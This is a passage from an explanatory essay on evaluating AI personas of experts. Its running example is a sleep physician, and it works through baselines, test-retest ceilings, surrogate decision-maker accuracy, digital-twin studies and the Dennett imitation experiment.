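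She can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice because of its wording. If the persona calls a patient "my friend", which Vale would never do, she may reject the reply before reaching the part about the dim light. She may also judge the reply more harshly because she knows software wrote it. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) cites experiments by Fiedler and Döpke in which evaluators preferred texts labeled as human-written, even though the texts were identical. The staff should therefore ask her about the advice and the wording separately, and let her approve one without the other.

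The design of the form also affects how many errors a reviewer catches. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they flagged an error let more errors through. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, and bonus payments made no consistent difference. Rejecting a reply should therefore take Vale no more effort than approving it, and she can write corrections in a later session.

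The staff can estimate how much she is letting through. They alter some replies so that they contradict advice she has already given, and mix them in with the rest. (She should know that this will happen, though not which replies.) If she approves a share *a* of the persona's real replies and a share *f* of the altered ones, then the share she would endorse with full attention is roughly

p = (a − f) / (1 − f)

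If she approves 80 per cent of the real replies and 30 per cent of the altered ones, p is 0.50 / 0.70, or 71 per cent. The formula assumes that she never rejects a good reply and that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the persona's own. If the planted errors are easier to spot, 71 per cent is too high.

### Choosing blind

In a blind choice, Vale sees perhaps four replies to the same message, unlabelled and in random order: one from the persona, one from the same model without the persona, one from a colleague and one she wrote herself months earlier. She can't favour a reply because of who she thinks wrote it. She also can't just approve a single draft without thinking, because she can see from the others that different advice was possible.

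However, the choice only shows which reply she likes best. All four might be bad, so she needs the option of rejecting them all. She may also recognise her own old reply. And fluent writing still has an advantage. HSE University's *How Do People Perceive AI-Generated Content?* describes an experiment in which people who didn't know the source of an answer more often preferred the AI's.

Style can sway experts too. *Computational Phenomenology of Borderline Personality Disorder* (2025) compared themes that clinical experts had identified in qualitative data with themes from models playing those experts. The experts preferred Gemini's themes over the other models'. The models differed little in content, so the preference was probably due to Gemini's style, which was closest to human writing. The original experts also found some of the AI's themes insightful, so an expert can sincerely endorse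 a point they hadn't made.

An editor can reduce the effect of style by rewriting all four replies in the same plain prose, as long as the rewrites keep the conditions attached to the advice. Removing the voice loses little information about judgement. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) tested AI twins that held first conversations on their owners' behalf and then judged the people they met. Making a twin sound like its owner lowered the accuracy of its judgements.

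### Using two methods together

It is probably best for Vale to answer first and review the persona's reply afterwards. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion used it mainly to correct their own diagnosis afterwards. Vale might become stubborn about an answer she has just written, so the staff should wait about a week before showing her the persona's.

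Suppose the persona's advice matches hers on 36 of the 60 questions, and she approves 14 of the other 24 replies when she reads them. Fidelity is then 60 per cent if it means giving the advice she would have given, and 83 per cent if it means giving advice she would approve. The clinic should report both figures, because the 14 extra replies may be good alternatives, or she may have approved them because of anchoring, in which seeing a suggestion pulls a person's judgement towards it. Showing her some replies altered to contain errors helps the clinic tell which.

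The clinic also has to record who wrote each reply. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) tested 184 people and found that they misremembered which ideas and texts were their own and which they had produced with AI. If staff file the persona's approved drafts with Vale's old replies, a later test may compare the persona with its own writing.

### What "would endorse" can mean

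Suppose a night-shift nurse with insomnia asks whether she may nap in the afternoon. Vale's book says that a short nap before three o'clock is fine. Vale has since become stricter, and if you asked her between appointments, she would say no naps. With ten minutes to think, she would notice that the nurse drives home at six in the morning, and would recommend a nap before each night shift so that the nurse doesn't fall asleep at the wheel. If a colleague then showed her a new trial in which a nap during the shift worked better, she would change her advice again.

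All four answers are Vale's, so a test has to specify which one counts. The book states her public position, so anyone can check the persona against it, but it may be out of date. Her immediate answer between appointments is a reasonable standard for a persona that replaces a quick question in the corridor. Patients who write to a clinic deserve the answer she would give after reflection.

The riskiest standard is what Vale would say after seeing new evidence, because the persona has to guess how she would react to a study she hasn't read. The staff can also apply this standard without noticing. If a reply cites a trial that is new to Vale and she approves the reply, the persona may have changed her view rather than predicted it. The staff can check for this by asking for her opinion before she sees the citation and again afterwards. Someone should also check that the trial exists.

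Even after a standard is chosen, Vale may answer the same message differently next month, which limits how high any persona can score.

### Choosing the questions

An expert's verdict reveals little about the persona where most colleagues would give the same advice, as Vale's 60 questions showed. In an extreme case, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 patients whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug rather than no treatment for a hypothetical stroke, and asked each patient's surrogate, who would decide on their behalf, to predict the answer. The surrogates were right 96 per cent of the time. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so predicting yes for everyone, without knowing anything about them, would have been slightly more accurate. The surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused the drug, and kappa was only 0.18.

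AI imitations of ordinary people have the same weakness. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that digital twins were only minimally better than empty personas at capturing how individuals think.

To find more revealing questions, the staff can give Vale and five other sleep physicians a large batch of patients' messages and pick out those where she disagrees with most of the others. They shouldn't pick questions because the model without the persona got them wrong, since that model would then automatically score zero and almost any persona would look better. The staff should also score the selected questions separately, because they don't represent an ordinary week's messages.

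The expert can also depart from what is now known to be true, and models know a great deal about that. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, built test statements around this conflict. They had models play ten historical figures and five generic characters from the same eras. For each persona they crossed what the person would have endorsed with what is true today, with 120 statements in each category. These are Sturgeon and colleagues' examples for Charles Darwin:

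| | Darwin would endorse | Darwin would reject |
|---|---|---|
| **False today** | The aether, an invisible medium filling space, carries light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| **True today** | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift |

A model needs no information about Darwin to output that natural selection occurs or that the Sun does not orbit the Earth. Questions about the aether and continental drift are better tests, because a faithful persona's answers have to contradict the model's default answers.

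The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 questions and answers per persona. The model then stayed in character on 98 per cent of questions about matters such as the persona's name and birthplace. To test how firmly it kept to the person's beliefs, they wrote one of those beliefs into the conversation as the persona's own statement, then objected that many experts disagree. The persona defended 65 per cent of the beliefs that are still considered true but only 14 per cent of those now known to be false. More intensive training, which used a written account of each character's worldview, raised the share of false beliefs it defended to 62 per cent.

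It's less clear that backing down was unfaithful. When challenged about the aether, Darwin's persona admitted that he was no physicist and had spoken with too much certainty. The real Darwin wrote in *The Variation of Animals and Plants under Domestication* (1868) that even the aether's existence was hypothetical, though everyone accepted the wave theory of light. The persona's retreat is arguably closer to that passage than its original claim was. Darwin might well have said that the aether carries light if someone had asked him in passing, and he would probably have dropped the idea if he had lived to read Einstein.

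Sturgeon and colleagues studied what models treat as true, and a simple division into "endorse" and "reject" works well for that. But Claude wrote their statements, and a newer version of Claude audited them. To test fidelity to Darwin himself, somebody would have to check each label against his books and letters.

### When the expert can't or won't answer

Even if Vale has only two hours, she can answer about 24 questions, which is still useful. The staff might choose half at random to estimate the persona's general score, and half from questions where she is likely to disagree with her colleagues.

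If the expert is dead, the staff can hold back some letters or late essays and use them as the answers the expert wrote first. Unpublished letters are best, because the model may have been trained on anything in print. An unwilling expert may have publicly objected to particular answers, as Angwin did, but those are likely to be the worst ones. Colleagues or former students can judge in the expert's place, but their help doesn't replace an unwilling expert's consent.

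The accuracy of substitutes also matters in medicine, where relatives often have to decide what treatment an unconscious patient would have wanted. For decades, researchers have asked patients what they would choose in imagined situations and separately asked relatives to predict the answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review with the same main title as the stroke study, pooled 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time, and those chosen by the patients were no more accurate than next of kin.

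A crude rule predicted patients' treatment choices as accurately as surrogates who knew them. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, based the rule on surveys of the American public. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1 per cent chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where the researchers could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and the surrogates 78.4 per cent.

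Later work has found much the same. A review of studies on dementia, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found agreement ranging from 33 to 100 per cent, with a median of 71. The evidence on whether talking beforehand helps is mixed. The 2006 review found no benefit, but one of the dementia studies, with 50 pairs, found that surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were more accurate. *I Wish I Knew* cites research in which such talks only made surrogates less likely to say that they didn't know. A clinic that picks Vale's closest colleague as her substitute might therefore get someone who is more confident but no more accurate.

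Surrogates make errors partly because they don't keep to the question of what the patient would choose. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates couldn't fully set aside their own wishes. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78 per cent of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. A former student of Vale's could easily do the same and approve whatever he thinks is good for the patient. The same paper cites a review in which relatives did better when researchers specifically told them to decide as the patient would, so the student should be told just as explicitly to judge as Vale would.

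Students have an advantage over relatives, who have rarely watched the patient make such a choice. A student may have seen Vale make hundreds of decisions and heard her reasons. We don't know whether that makes students more accurate, because studies tend to use substitutes without checking their accuracy. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (2026) used three senior annotators with PhD-level training to judge whether models had reproduced the thinking of particular scholars. The annotators classed at least 89 per cent of the outputs as imitation of the scholar's earlier work or as failed attempts to go further. Their agreement was moderate (kappa 0.43), and the scholars themselves didn't rate the outputs.

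The general public is an even worse choice. In a 2026 study by Herbold and colleagues, reported by 404 Media, more than half of the participants rated a chatbot's impersonation as more authentic than the real person's answers.

A clinic can test a substitute for the expert before relying on one. Vale answers 40 questions, two former students independently predict her answers, and the staff compare the students' accuracy with that of always giving the standard advice. As with the persona, the questions on which her advice differs from the standard matter most. If the expert is dead, the test can use answers from letters that the students have never read.

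## Scoring the persona against the expert's own answers

Once the staff have Vale's answers to the 60 questions, they can count how many of the persona's answers match hers. They put each question to the persona in a fresh conversation, so that one reply can't influence the next. Somebody who doesn't know which model wrote each reply then compares the recommendations in it, and any conditions attached to them, with Vale's. Suppose the persona matches her on 42 questions, or 70 per cent. The staff can't conclude much from that score until they know how a model with no information about Vale would score, and how Vale herself would score if she answered the questions again.

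### The baseline and the ceiling

A persona can match Vale on standard advice without being faithful to her. The generic baseline is the score a predictor gets without any information about the expert. One version uses the same model with the persona removed. If that model matches Vale on 39 of the 60 questions, or 65 per cent, the persona has added only three matches. The other uses the average human answer, here the advice most sleep physicians would give. The two versions can produce quite different scores because models don't always give the standard advice.

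No persona could be expected to match Vale on all 60 questions, because she doesn't always agree with herself. The staff send her the same questions four weeks later, when she should have forgotten most of her first answers, and she gives the same advice on 48 of the 60, or 80 per cent. The limit this inconsistency sets on measurable agreement is called the test–retest ceiling.

The staff can now report the persona's score in two ways:

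share of the ceiling = persona / retest = 70 / 80 = 87.5 per cent

share of the gap closed = (persona − baseline) / (retest − baseline) = (70 − 65) / (80 − 65) = 33 per cent

The share of the gap closed measures what the clinic gained by building a persona, because it leaves out what the model could do without one. The share of the ceiling looks more impressive, but the model with no persona would score 81 per cent on it.

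Vale's 80 per cent is only a rough estimate of the limit on a persona's score. Suppose every question has two possible answers. If she wavers equally on all of them, she must give her usual answer about 89 per cent of the time to agree with herself 80 per cent of the time. A persona that always gave her usual answer would then match her 89 per cent of the time, more often than she matches herself. But if she is certain about 36 questions and answers the other 24 at random, no persona could average more than 80 per cent. The real limit is somewhere between these two figures, and asking her a third time would help to locate it.

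### What 60 questions can show

With 60 questions, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the persona's 70 per cent score runs from about 58 to 80. The comparison with the plain model is just as uncertain. If only the persona is right on nine questions and only the plain model is right on six, the persona leads by 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13 points, so it could be worse than the plain model. Fifteen coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as nine to six about 61 per cent of the time.

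The persona's distance from the ceiling is also uncertain. Suppose Vale's second answers match her first on 12 questions that the persona missed, and the persona matches her first answers on six questions where she changed her answer. The persona then scores 10 points below the ceiling, with a margin of error of about 14 points, so it may have closed none of the gap or all of it.

Reducing the margin of error on the 5-point lead to 5 points would take about 380 questions, or 32 hours of Vale's time. Asking questions on which she disagrees with most of her colleagues would take less of her time. On 60 of those, the plain model might match her 12 times and the persona 27 times, with the persona matching her on 20 questions the plain model missed and missing five the plain model matched. The persona would then lead by 25 points with a margin of error of 15, which is enough to show that it has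 picked up something about Vale.

### Where the 85 per cent figure comes from

The best-known result of this kind comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and views on public issues. The researchers put each transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person. The participants and their simulations took the same surveys, and the participants took them again two weeks later.

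On the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour, the simulations matched 69 per cent of participants' answers, while the participants matched 81 per cent of their own. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 85 per cent. This score measures the simulations' accuracy relative to participants' own consistency and, as *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out, is not the share of answers the simulations got right. It covers questionnaires and set tasks, not conversation. Simulations given only a participant's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 71 per cent on the same measure.

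A revised version of the paper, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, also reports how often the most common answer was right, so readers can calculate the share of the gap closed.

| Predictor | Answers matched | Share of the ceiling | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 35% | 44% | Below zero |
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
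| Simulation from interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Simulation from interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Participants two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Giving everyone the most common answer reaches 75 per cent of the ceiling, so 87 per cent is less impressive than it looks. But closing about half the gap between that baseline and the ceiling with one interview is a substantial result.

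Park and colleagues also checked whether each simulation resembled the person it was based on more than it resembled a generic simulation. Simulations built from demographics agreed with the generic simulation on 75 per cent of answers and with the real person on only 61 per cent. Those built from interviews and surveys agreed with the generic simulation on 64 per cent and with the real person on 73 per cent. Vale's staff can run the same check without collecting more data, by counting how often the persona agrees with the plain model and how often it agrees with Vale.

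Some of the success came from looking up answers in the interviews, which stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Vale's staff have left out questions she has answered in print. They could also mark the questions whose answers can be inferred from her writings, and score those separately. A persona that does well only on those questions may still be useful, but it is mostly applying what she has written.

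In games where participants divided real money, none of the simulations predicted people's choices better than guessing everyone's average choice, although the participants repeated their own choices fairly closely. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express without showing how they act when something is at stake. Vale's newsletter could have the same weakness, since it records what she tells the public rather than what she decides when a particular patient writes to her.

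### Nineteen new studies

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got much weaker results. Each digital twin was a language model given one person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, thinking skills, economic preferences and other matters. The researchers then invited those people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article. In all, 1,784 people took part. *Science Advances* published the paper in 2026, according to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*.

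The accuracy score measures how close the twin's answer came, relative to the length of the scale. For example, if a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.83. Peng and colleagues compared the full twins with three simpler predictors:

| Predictor | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no persona | 0.734 | 0.080 |
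| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model with the full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Adding hundreds of a person's answers to 14 demographic facts barely improved the twins' accuracy. It improved the correlation more, and Peng and colleagues explain why with an example. Two people of similar background rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins built from the full record might answer 3 and 5. All four predictions are off by one point, so accuracy is the same, but only the twins built from the full record rank the two people correctly.

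Park's team reported much higher correlations, partly because they correlated each person's answers across questions. A model can do well on that measure by learning which questions get high answers from nearly everyone. Peng and colleagues correlated the answers to each question across people, which removes this advantage. They compare their average of about 0.20 to the correlation between height and intelligence.

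A better model alone may not fix this. The researchers tried several models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation from any arrangement was 0.23, from GPT-4.1. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in two further evaluations, where twins could reproduce average effects but revealed little about which individuals differed from the average.

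Vale's staff can't copy Peng's correlation, because they have only one person to correlate. They can get a similar safeguard by asking other sleep physicians the same questions and subtracting their average answer to each from Vale's. The persona then has to predict how Vale differs from her colleagues.

### Splitting an answer into parts

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, applied this idea to data from four earlier projects, including Peng's. They divide an answer into four parts:

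answer = item mean + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise

Suppose the staff ask sleep physicians how strongly, from 0 to 100, they would advise a certain patient to get out of bed. Their average answer, the item mean, is 70. Vale says 20, so her deviation is −50. Part of that may be her general style: if she gives every kind of advice about 10 points less strongly than her colleagues, her person signal is −10. Her dislike of sending older patients around a dark house accounts for another −35. This is the person-by-item signal, her stable view on this question. The remaining −5 is noise. Four weeks later the noise might be +5, and she would answer 30.

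A single answer doesn't show which part of a deviation is noise, so researchers need people to answer the same questions twice to estimate how much each part contributes on average. Ahn and colleagues used a survey in which 2,057 people answered questions from a set of 49 twice, about four weeks apart. Person-by-item signal made up 54.8 per cent of the variance in deviations from the item means, person signal made up 6.4 per cent and noise made up 38.8 per cent.

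The two kinds of signal add up to 61.2 per cent of the variance. No predictor can be expected to explain more than that, because the rest changes from one occasion to the next. This is a more rigorous ceiling than Vale's retest score, because a person's first answers also contain noise and so explain only about 37 per cent of the variance in their second answers (the square of 0.612).

To score a model, the researchers subtract the item mean from both the person's answer and the prediction, then square the correlation between the two sets of deviations:

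share explained = [correlation of (answer − item mean) with (prediction − item mean)]²

Using each person's other survey answers, GPT-4.1-mini explained 5.3 per cent by this measure. The person's own first answers, though noisy, would have explained about seven times as much.

The model's 5.3 per cent is about 9 per cent of the full ceiling of 61.2 per cent. The model recovered roughly a third of the person signal but only a tenth of the person-by-item signal. People's own earlier answers to the same questions, which the model never received, recovered 58 per cent of the person-by-item signal. Most of what the model missed was therefore a stable part of people's views.

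The average answer also beat the model in all four projects, on accuracy scales where 100 is perfect.

| Data | Model's accuracy | Average answer's accuracy | Share of deviations explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng's studies | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Survey with repeated answers | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| 2016 US election survey | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| Social science experiments | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

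On the survey with repeated answers, people reproduced their own answers with an accuracy of 81.6. The model reached 89 per cent of that accuracy, whereas predicting the average answer reached 93 per cent.

Vale's persona could be in the same position, because it matched her answers on 70 per cent of the 60 questions, while always giving the standard advice would have matched them on 75 per cent.

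This baseline has an advantage over the model because it uses other people's answers to the very question being asked. Accuracy scores also favour cautious predictions, because an average answer is rarely far wrong. Neither point explains the models' poor results on the share of deviations explained. The models had still learned something about individuals, because when Ahn and colleagues reassigned the predictions in Peng's studies to other participants, the share explained fell from 4.4 per cent to less than 0.04.

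### Richer personas and fine-tuning

Adding information helped only slightly. In Peng's studies, the share explained rose from 0.1 per cent with no persona to 2.2 per cent with demographics and 4.4 per cent with the full record. Ridge regression, an ordinary statistical method, explained 9 per cent from the same records. The regression had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to each question, but its result shows that the records contained more information than the model used.

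On ten questions about support for public policies, the model recovered person-by-item signal equal to 13.4 per cent of the variance in deviations. On 29 questions outside that task, it recovered only 0.4 per cent, although people's views were about equally stable in both sets. The difference is probably because the personas included party and political ideology. A record seems to help when it is relevant to the question, and Vale's articles about insomnia are much more relevant to her patients' questions than a personality test is.

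Fine-tuning reduced recovery of the person-by-item signal in both comparisons, from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points in Peng's studies and from 5.7 to 0.5 in the repeated survey. Yet in Peng's studies it raised the spread of the twins' answers from 63 to 93 per cent of the human spread. The twins differed from one another almost as much as people do, but their differences matched those between the real people less often. A fine-tuned Vale could likewise become more opinionated without its answers getting closer to Vale's own.

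Two models are weak evidence against fine-tuning in general, and Peng's model followed instructions less well after training. Fine-tuning may have done poorly because its gains did not carry over to new questions. A model fine-tuned on 170 of the social science experiments explained 7.6 per cent of deviations in those experiments but 0.7 per cent in 40 new ones, where an untuned model explained 1.8 per cent. Park and colleagues had more success when they fine-tuned a model on other participants' answers to the same tasks they later tested. Vale's staff should therefore judge a fine-tuned persona only on questions unlike those in its training.

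### Two more encouraging studies

In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey. With one of their models, accuracy was about 0.65 with no persona, 0.71 with demographics and 0.76 with the full record of more than 700 answers. The full record raised accuracy by about 11 points over no persona, compared with 1.4 in Peng's studies. The best correlation across people was 0.59, three times Peng's.

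The full record helped most where the generic answer was wrong. Compared with demographics alone, it added 8.6 points on the hardest third of questions and 2.2 on the easiest third. But the test questions were a random sample from the same survey as the twin's material, and about two-thirds covered work, income, housing and migration. A twin can often infer such facts from related ones. Only about 4 per cent of the test questions concerned attitudes, values and personality, which are closer to what Vale's persona has to predict.

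The participants closest to experts are the chief financial officers in *CFOs Meet LLMs* (Graham, Harvey and Jha, 2026). GPT-5.4 played each officer and predicted how optimistic that person would say they were about the US economy, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers compared its predictions with 6,075 real answers from 2002 to 2025.

Graham and colleagues then varied the prompt on a subset of 3,594 answers. A profile of the officer and company, a web search, or both explained about 10 per cent of the variation. The officer's earlier ratings alone explained 31 per cent, and all three sources combined explained 38 per cent. The model wasn't merely copying the last rating, since its predictions still helped after the researchers accounted for that rating.

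This suggests that Vale's past replies to patients are more useful than her biography. But the officers answered the same question every few months, while her persona is supposed to handle questions she has never answered.

### Would an expert be easier to imitate?

Results should be better for Vale than for a survey respondent, because she has written a book and eighty articles on the subject of the test, and the reasons behind her views can carry over to new cases. She has also spent years deciding whether patients should stay in bed, whereas a respondent who has never thought about hiring algorithms may make up an answer on the spot.

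However, professional training pushes experts towards the same answers, which makes the average expert's answer a harder baseline for the persona to beat. Experts can also be inconsistent with themselves. In 2016, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues cited a finding that when pathologists assessed the severity of the same biopsies twice, their two sets of ratings had a correlation of only 0.61.

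A proper test would need several experts in one field. Twenty widely published sleep physicians could each answer the same 150 new questions, then repeat 50 of them four weeks later. This would take each physician about 17 hours at five minutes per answer. The researchers would build a persona of each physician from material written before the test, then compare four predictors of that physician's answers: the persona, the same model told only that it is a sleep physician, the personas of the other 19, and the other physicians' average answer.

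The main result would be the share of each physician's stable disagreement with the others that their own persona predicts. Building some personas from published work alone and others from past replies to patients would show which material matters. The researchers should also check how much the personas differ from one another. In *The Persona Fidelity Gap*, personas of Amazon reviewers ranked individual products well but were much more alike than matched real users, with similarity scores of 0.94 to 0.99 compared with 0.56 to 0.68.

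Nobody seems to have run such a study on experts giving advice. Vale's clinic could run a small version by having five colleagues answer her 60 questions and scoring her persona against all six physicians. If the persona matches the colleagues as often as it matches Vale, it is imitating sleep physicians in general rather than Vale in particular.

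## Testing whether readers can tell the persona from the expert

The staff could save Vale's time by mixing the persona's replies with ones she has already written and asking people who know her work to pick out hers. This test is easy to run, but a persona can pass it without being faithful.

### The Dennett experiment

In 2022 the philosopher Daniel Dennett, known for his work on consciousness and free will, let researchers train a language model to imitate him. *Creating a large language model of a philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023) describes how they fine-tuned GPT-3, then OpenAI's most powerful model, on 15 of his books and 269 of his articles. The training made four passes through this text, which was about two million words long.

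The researchers asked Dennett ten questions, on subjects such as God, the self and whether animals suffer, and he answered each in 40 to 122 words. They put the same questions to the model and kept the first four usable answers to each, whatever their quality. They discarded answers that were too short, one that described Dennett in the third person and one that might have caused offence. They cut the model's answers to about the length of Dennett's and made the quotation marks and dashes uniform.

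Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work then saw his answer to each question alongside the four machine answers and guessed which was his. Most had read more than a thousand pages of his writing. They chose correctly 51 per cent of the time. Random guessing would have been right 20 per cent of the time, and the researchers had predicted that the experts would score at least 80 per cent.

Two other groups took the test, 302 readers of Eric Schwitzgebel's philosophy blog, most with graduate degrees in philosophy, and 98 graduates recruited online. Few in the online group had heard of Dennett, so the researchers asked them which answer came from a real philosopher. Everyone also rated how closely each answer resembled what Dennett, or a real philosopher, might say, from 1 ("not at all like") to 5 ("exactly like").

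| Readers | Correct choices | Rating of Dennett's answers | Rating of machine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett | 51% | 3.73 | 2.34 |
| Blog readers | 48% | 3.60 | 2.65 |
| Online participants | 24% | 3.11 | 3.08 |

The experts' 51 per cent success rate partly reflects the number of machine answers, since an expert chooses wrongly if any one of the four looks better than Dennett's. Under the usual statistical assumptions about such choices, the same experts would be right about 77 per cent of the time when choosing between Dennett's answer and a single machine answer. The ratings are more informative than the success rate about the typical machine answer, which the experts rated closer to "a little like" Dennett than "somewhat like" him.

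### What the experts noticed

The experts did best on the questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, with 80 and 76 per cent correct. Dennett called them "Dave" and "Jerry", while the model almost always used surnames, and some readers noticed. Without those two questions, the experts' score would have been 44 per cent. Readers could have identified a machine answer by the surname even if it described Dennett's opinion of Chalmers perfectly.

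Other cues were less reliable. Dennett's answer on free will ends with a joke about having to institutionalise anyone who lost the ability to consider reasons. In the comments on *Results* (2022), the Splintered Mind blog post that announced the findings, one reader took the joke for a typical GPT-3 lapse, while another said such sudden turns had helped them identify Dennett.

A reader who looks for an expert's favourite phrases may mistake the model for the expert. Schwitzgebel and colleagues searched Dennett's works for five-word strings from the model's answers and from his own. They found 124 different strings from the model's 3,240 words and 18 from Dennett's 745, or about 38 per thousand words for the model and 24 for Dennett.

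On two questions, more experts chose a machine answer than chose Dennett's. One was about free will, where 11 of the 25 picked a bland machine answer about there being different types of freedom. Dennett is a compatibilist, meaning he thinks free will can exist even if physical causes determine everything we do. The machine answer makes a standard compatibilist point, so it would fit many of his colleagues as well as it fits him.

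The other question was whether anyone could build a robot with beliefs. Dennett wrote that today's smart machines have no beliefs because they can't act on them, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to have a baby. Only five experts chose his answer, while eleven chose a machine answer saying that some robots already have beliefs and desires.

The experts picked an answer that contradicts what Dennett wrote that day but is arguably closer to what he thinks. He later told the researchers he wished he had added a sentence, because he does regard chess computers as very limited agents, with beliefs about where the pieces are. The experts' choice therefore isn't clear evidence that they fell for the style of an answer that got his view wrong. A test that uses one short reply as its answer key would mark the experts wrong, along with any persona that gave the fuller view.

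Some machine answers misstated Dennett's views with no such excuse. One said that chimpanzees were very unlikely to suffer, and compared treating them humanely to treating a stone well. Another described consciousness as one of the "great unmeasured forces in the universe". The experts gave each answer an average rating of 1.20. The online participants rated how much each answer seemed like something a real philosopher might say, and gave the one about consciousness 3.59, higher than their average for Dennett's own answers. Vale's patients are in much the same position as those participants.

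Dennett's own opinion of the machine answers is the best evidence about fidelity, but there is little of it. Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher* quotes him as calling most of them "pretty good" and a few nonsense, and saying he would sign on to a few of the best. If he had judged each of the 40, we could compare the answers that fooled experts with the ones he endorsed.

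GPT-3 is an old model, and a current one would probably fool more of the experts. The researchers stress that the experiment wasn't a Turing test, in which a judge can question the machine at length, and they expect that Dennett experts would have spotted the model in that kind of conversation.

### Plausible or distinctive

The free-will answer was plausible for Dennett but not distinctive of him. Merrill and Srivastava measure these two qualities separately in *Point of Order* (2025). They used meeting transcripts to build personas of people who speak at a Washington appeals court, a Virginia school board and a New Zealand district council.

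For plausibility they use the classifier fool rate. They train a separate program for each speaker to distinguish that person's real remarks from everyone else's, then run the persona's remarks through it:

fool rate = persona's remarks accepted as the target speaker's / all the persona's remarks

For distinctiveness they use speaker attribution accuracy. Here a single program has to name the speaker of each remark, choosing from everyone in the group:

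attribution accuracy = persona's remarks attributed to the target speaker / all the persona's remarks

For example, any member of a school board might say "I second the motion," so each member's program could accept the remark, but nobody could tell from it who was speaking.

Personas built on the Qwen model with a prompt alone had a fool rate of 33 per cent and an attribution accuracy of 15 per cent. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on transcripts that labelled what each speaker was doing, such as proposing a motion. The fool rate rose to 61 per cent and the attribution accuracy to 33 per cent. Most of the remarks were now plausible for the person being imitated, but the program could identify that person only a third of the time.

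Crowdworkers who saw a short real excerpt beside a simulated one picked out the real one 45.5 per cent of the time, slightly below chance. They were judging whether the exchange sounded like a real meeting, so a simulated one could pass even if the model had given one member's opinions to another.

Attribution accuracy can also be low because the program is bad at recognising the speaker. Merrill and Srivastava therefore leave out speakers whose real remarks the programs recognised poorly. Vale's staff should likewise check how often readers recognise her real replies before concluding that the persona is unfaithful.

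A persona can also be distinctive but inaccurate. Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026), in *Back in Style*, had models play eight kinds of customer, including an anxious one and an angry one. They measured whether software could tell the personas apart by their writing, and separately whether each persona hedged, apologised or used emoji as much as its instructions specified. If the anxious customer came out blunt and the angry one timid, they would be easy to tell apart even though neither matched its instructions.

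Two of the researchers' precautions would suit any such test. They gave every persona the same scenarios, so the subject of a conversation couldn't reveal which persona was speaking. They also shuffled the persona labels at random and checked that the measured separation fell to chance.

### Opinion and style

*TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests which aspects of a person models imitate well. It gave models the past messages of Chinese microbloggers and Telegram users, or the background and earlier lines of characters in novels. In one task, the model had to pick the person's real reply from four options. In another, the model wrote its own reply, and GPT-5 judged whether that reply or one of three decoys best fit the person.

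The models were much better at picking the real reply than at writing one like it. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the real reply 76.2 per cent of the time and GPT-5 71.2 per cent, but the judge preferred the replies they wrote to the decoys only about 48 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 25 per cent. The judge also rated how closely the written replies resembled the real ones on a scale from 1 to 5, and no model averaged more than 2.13. A Vale persona that can recognise her advice in a multiple-choice test may therefore still fail to write advice like hers.

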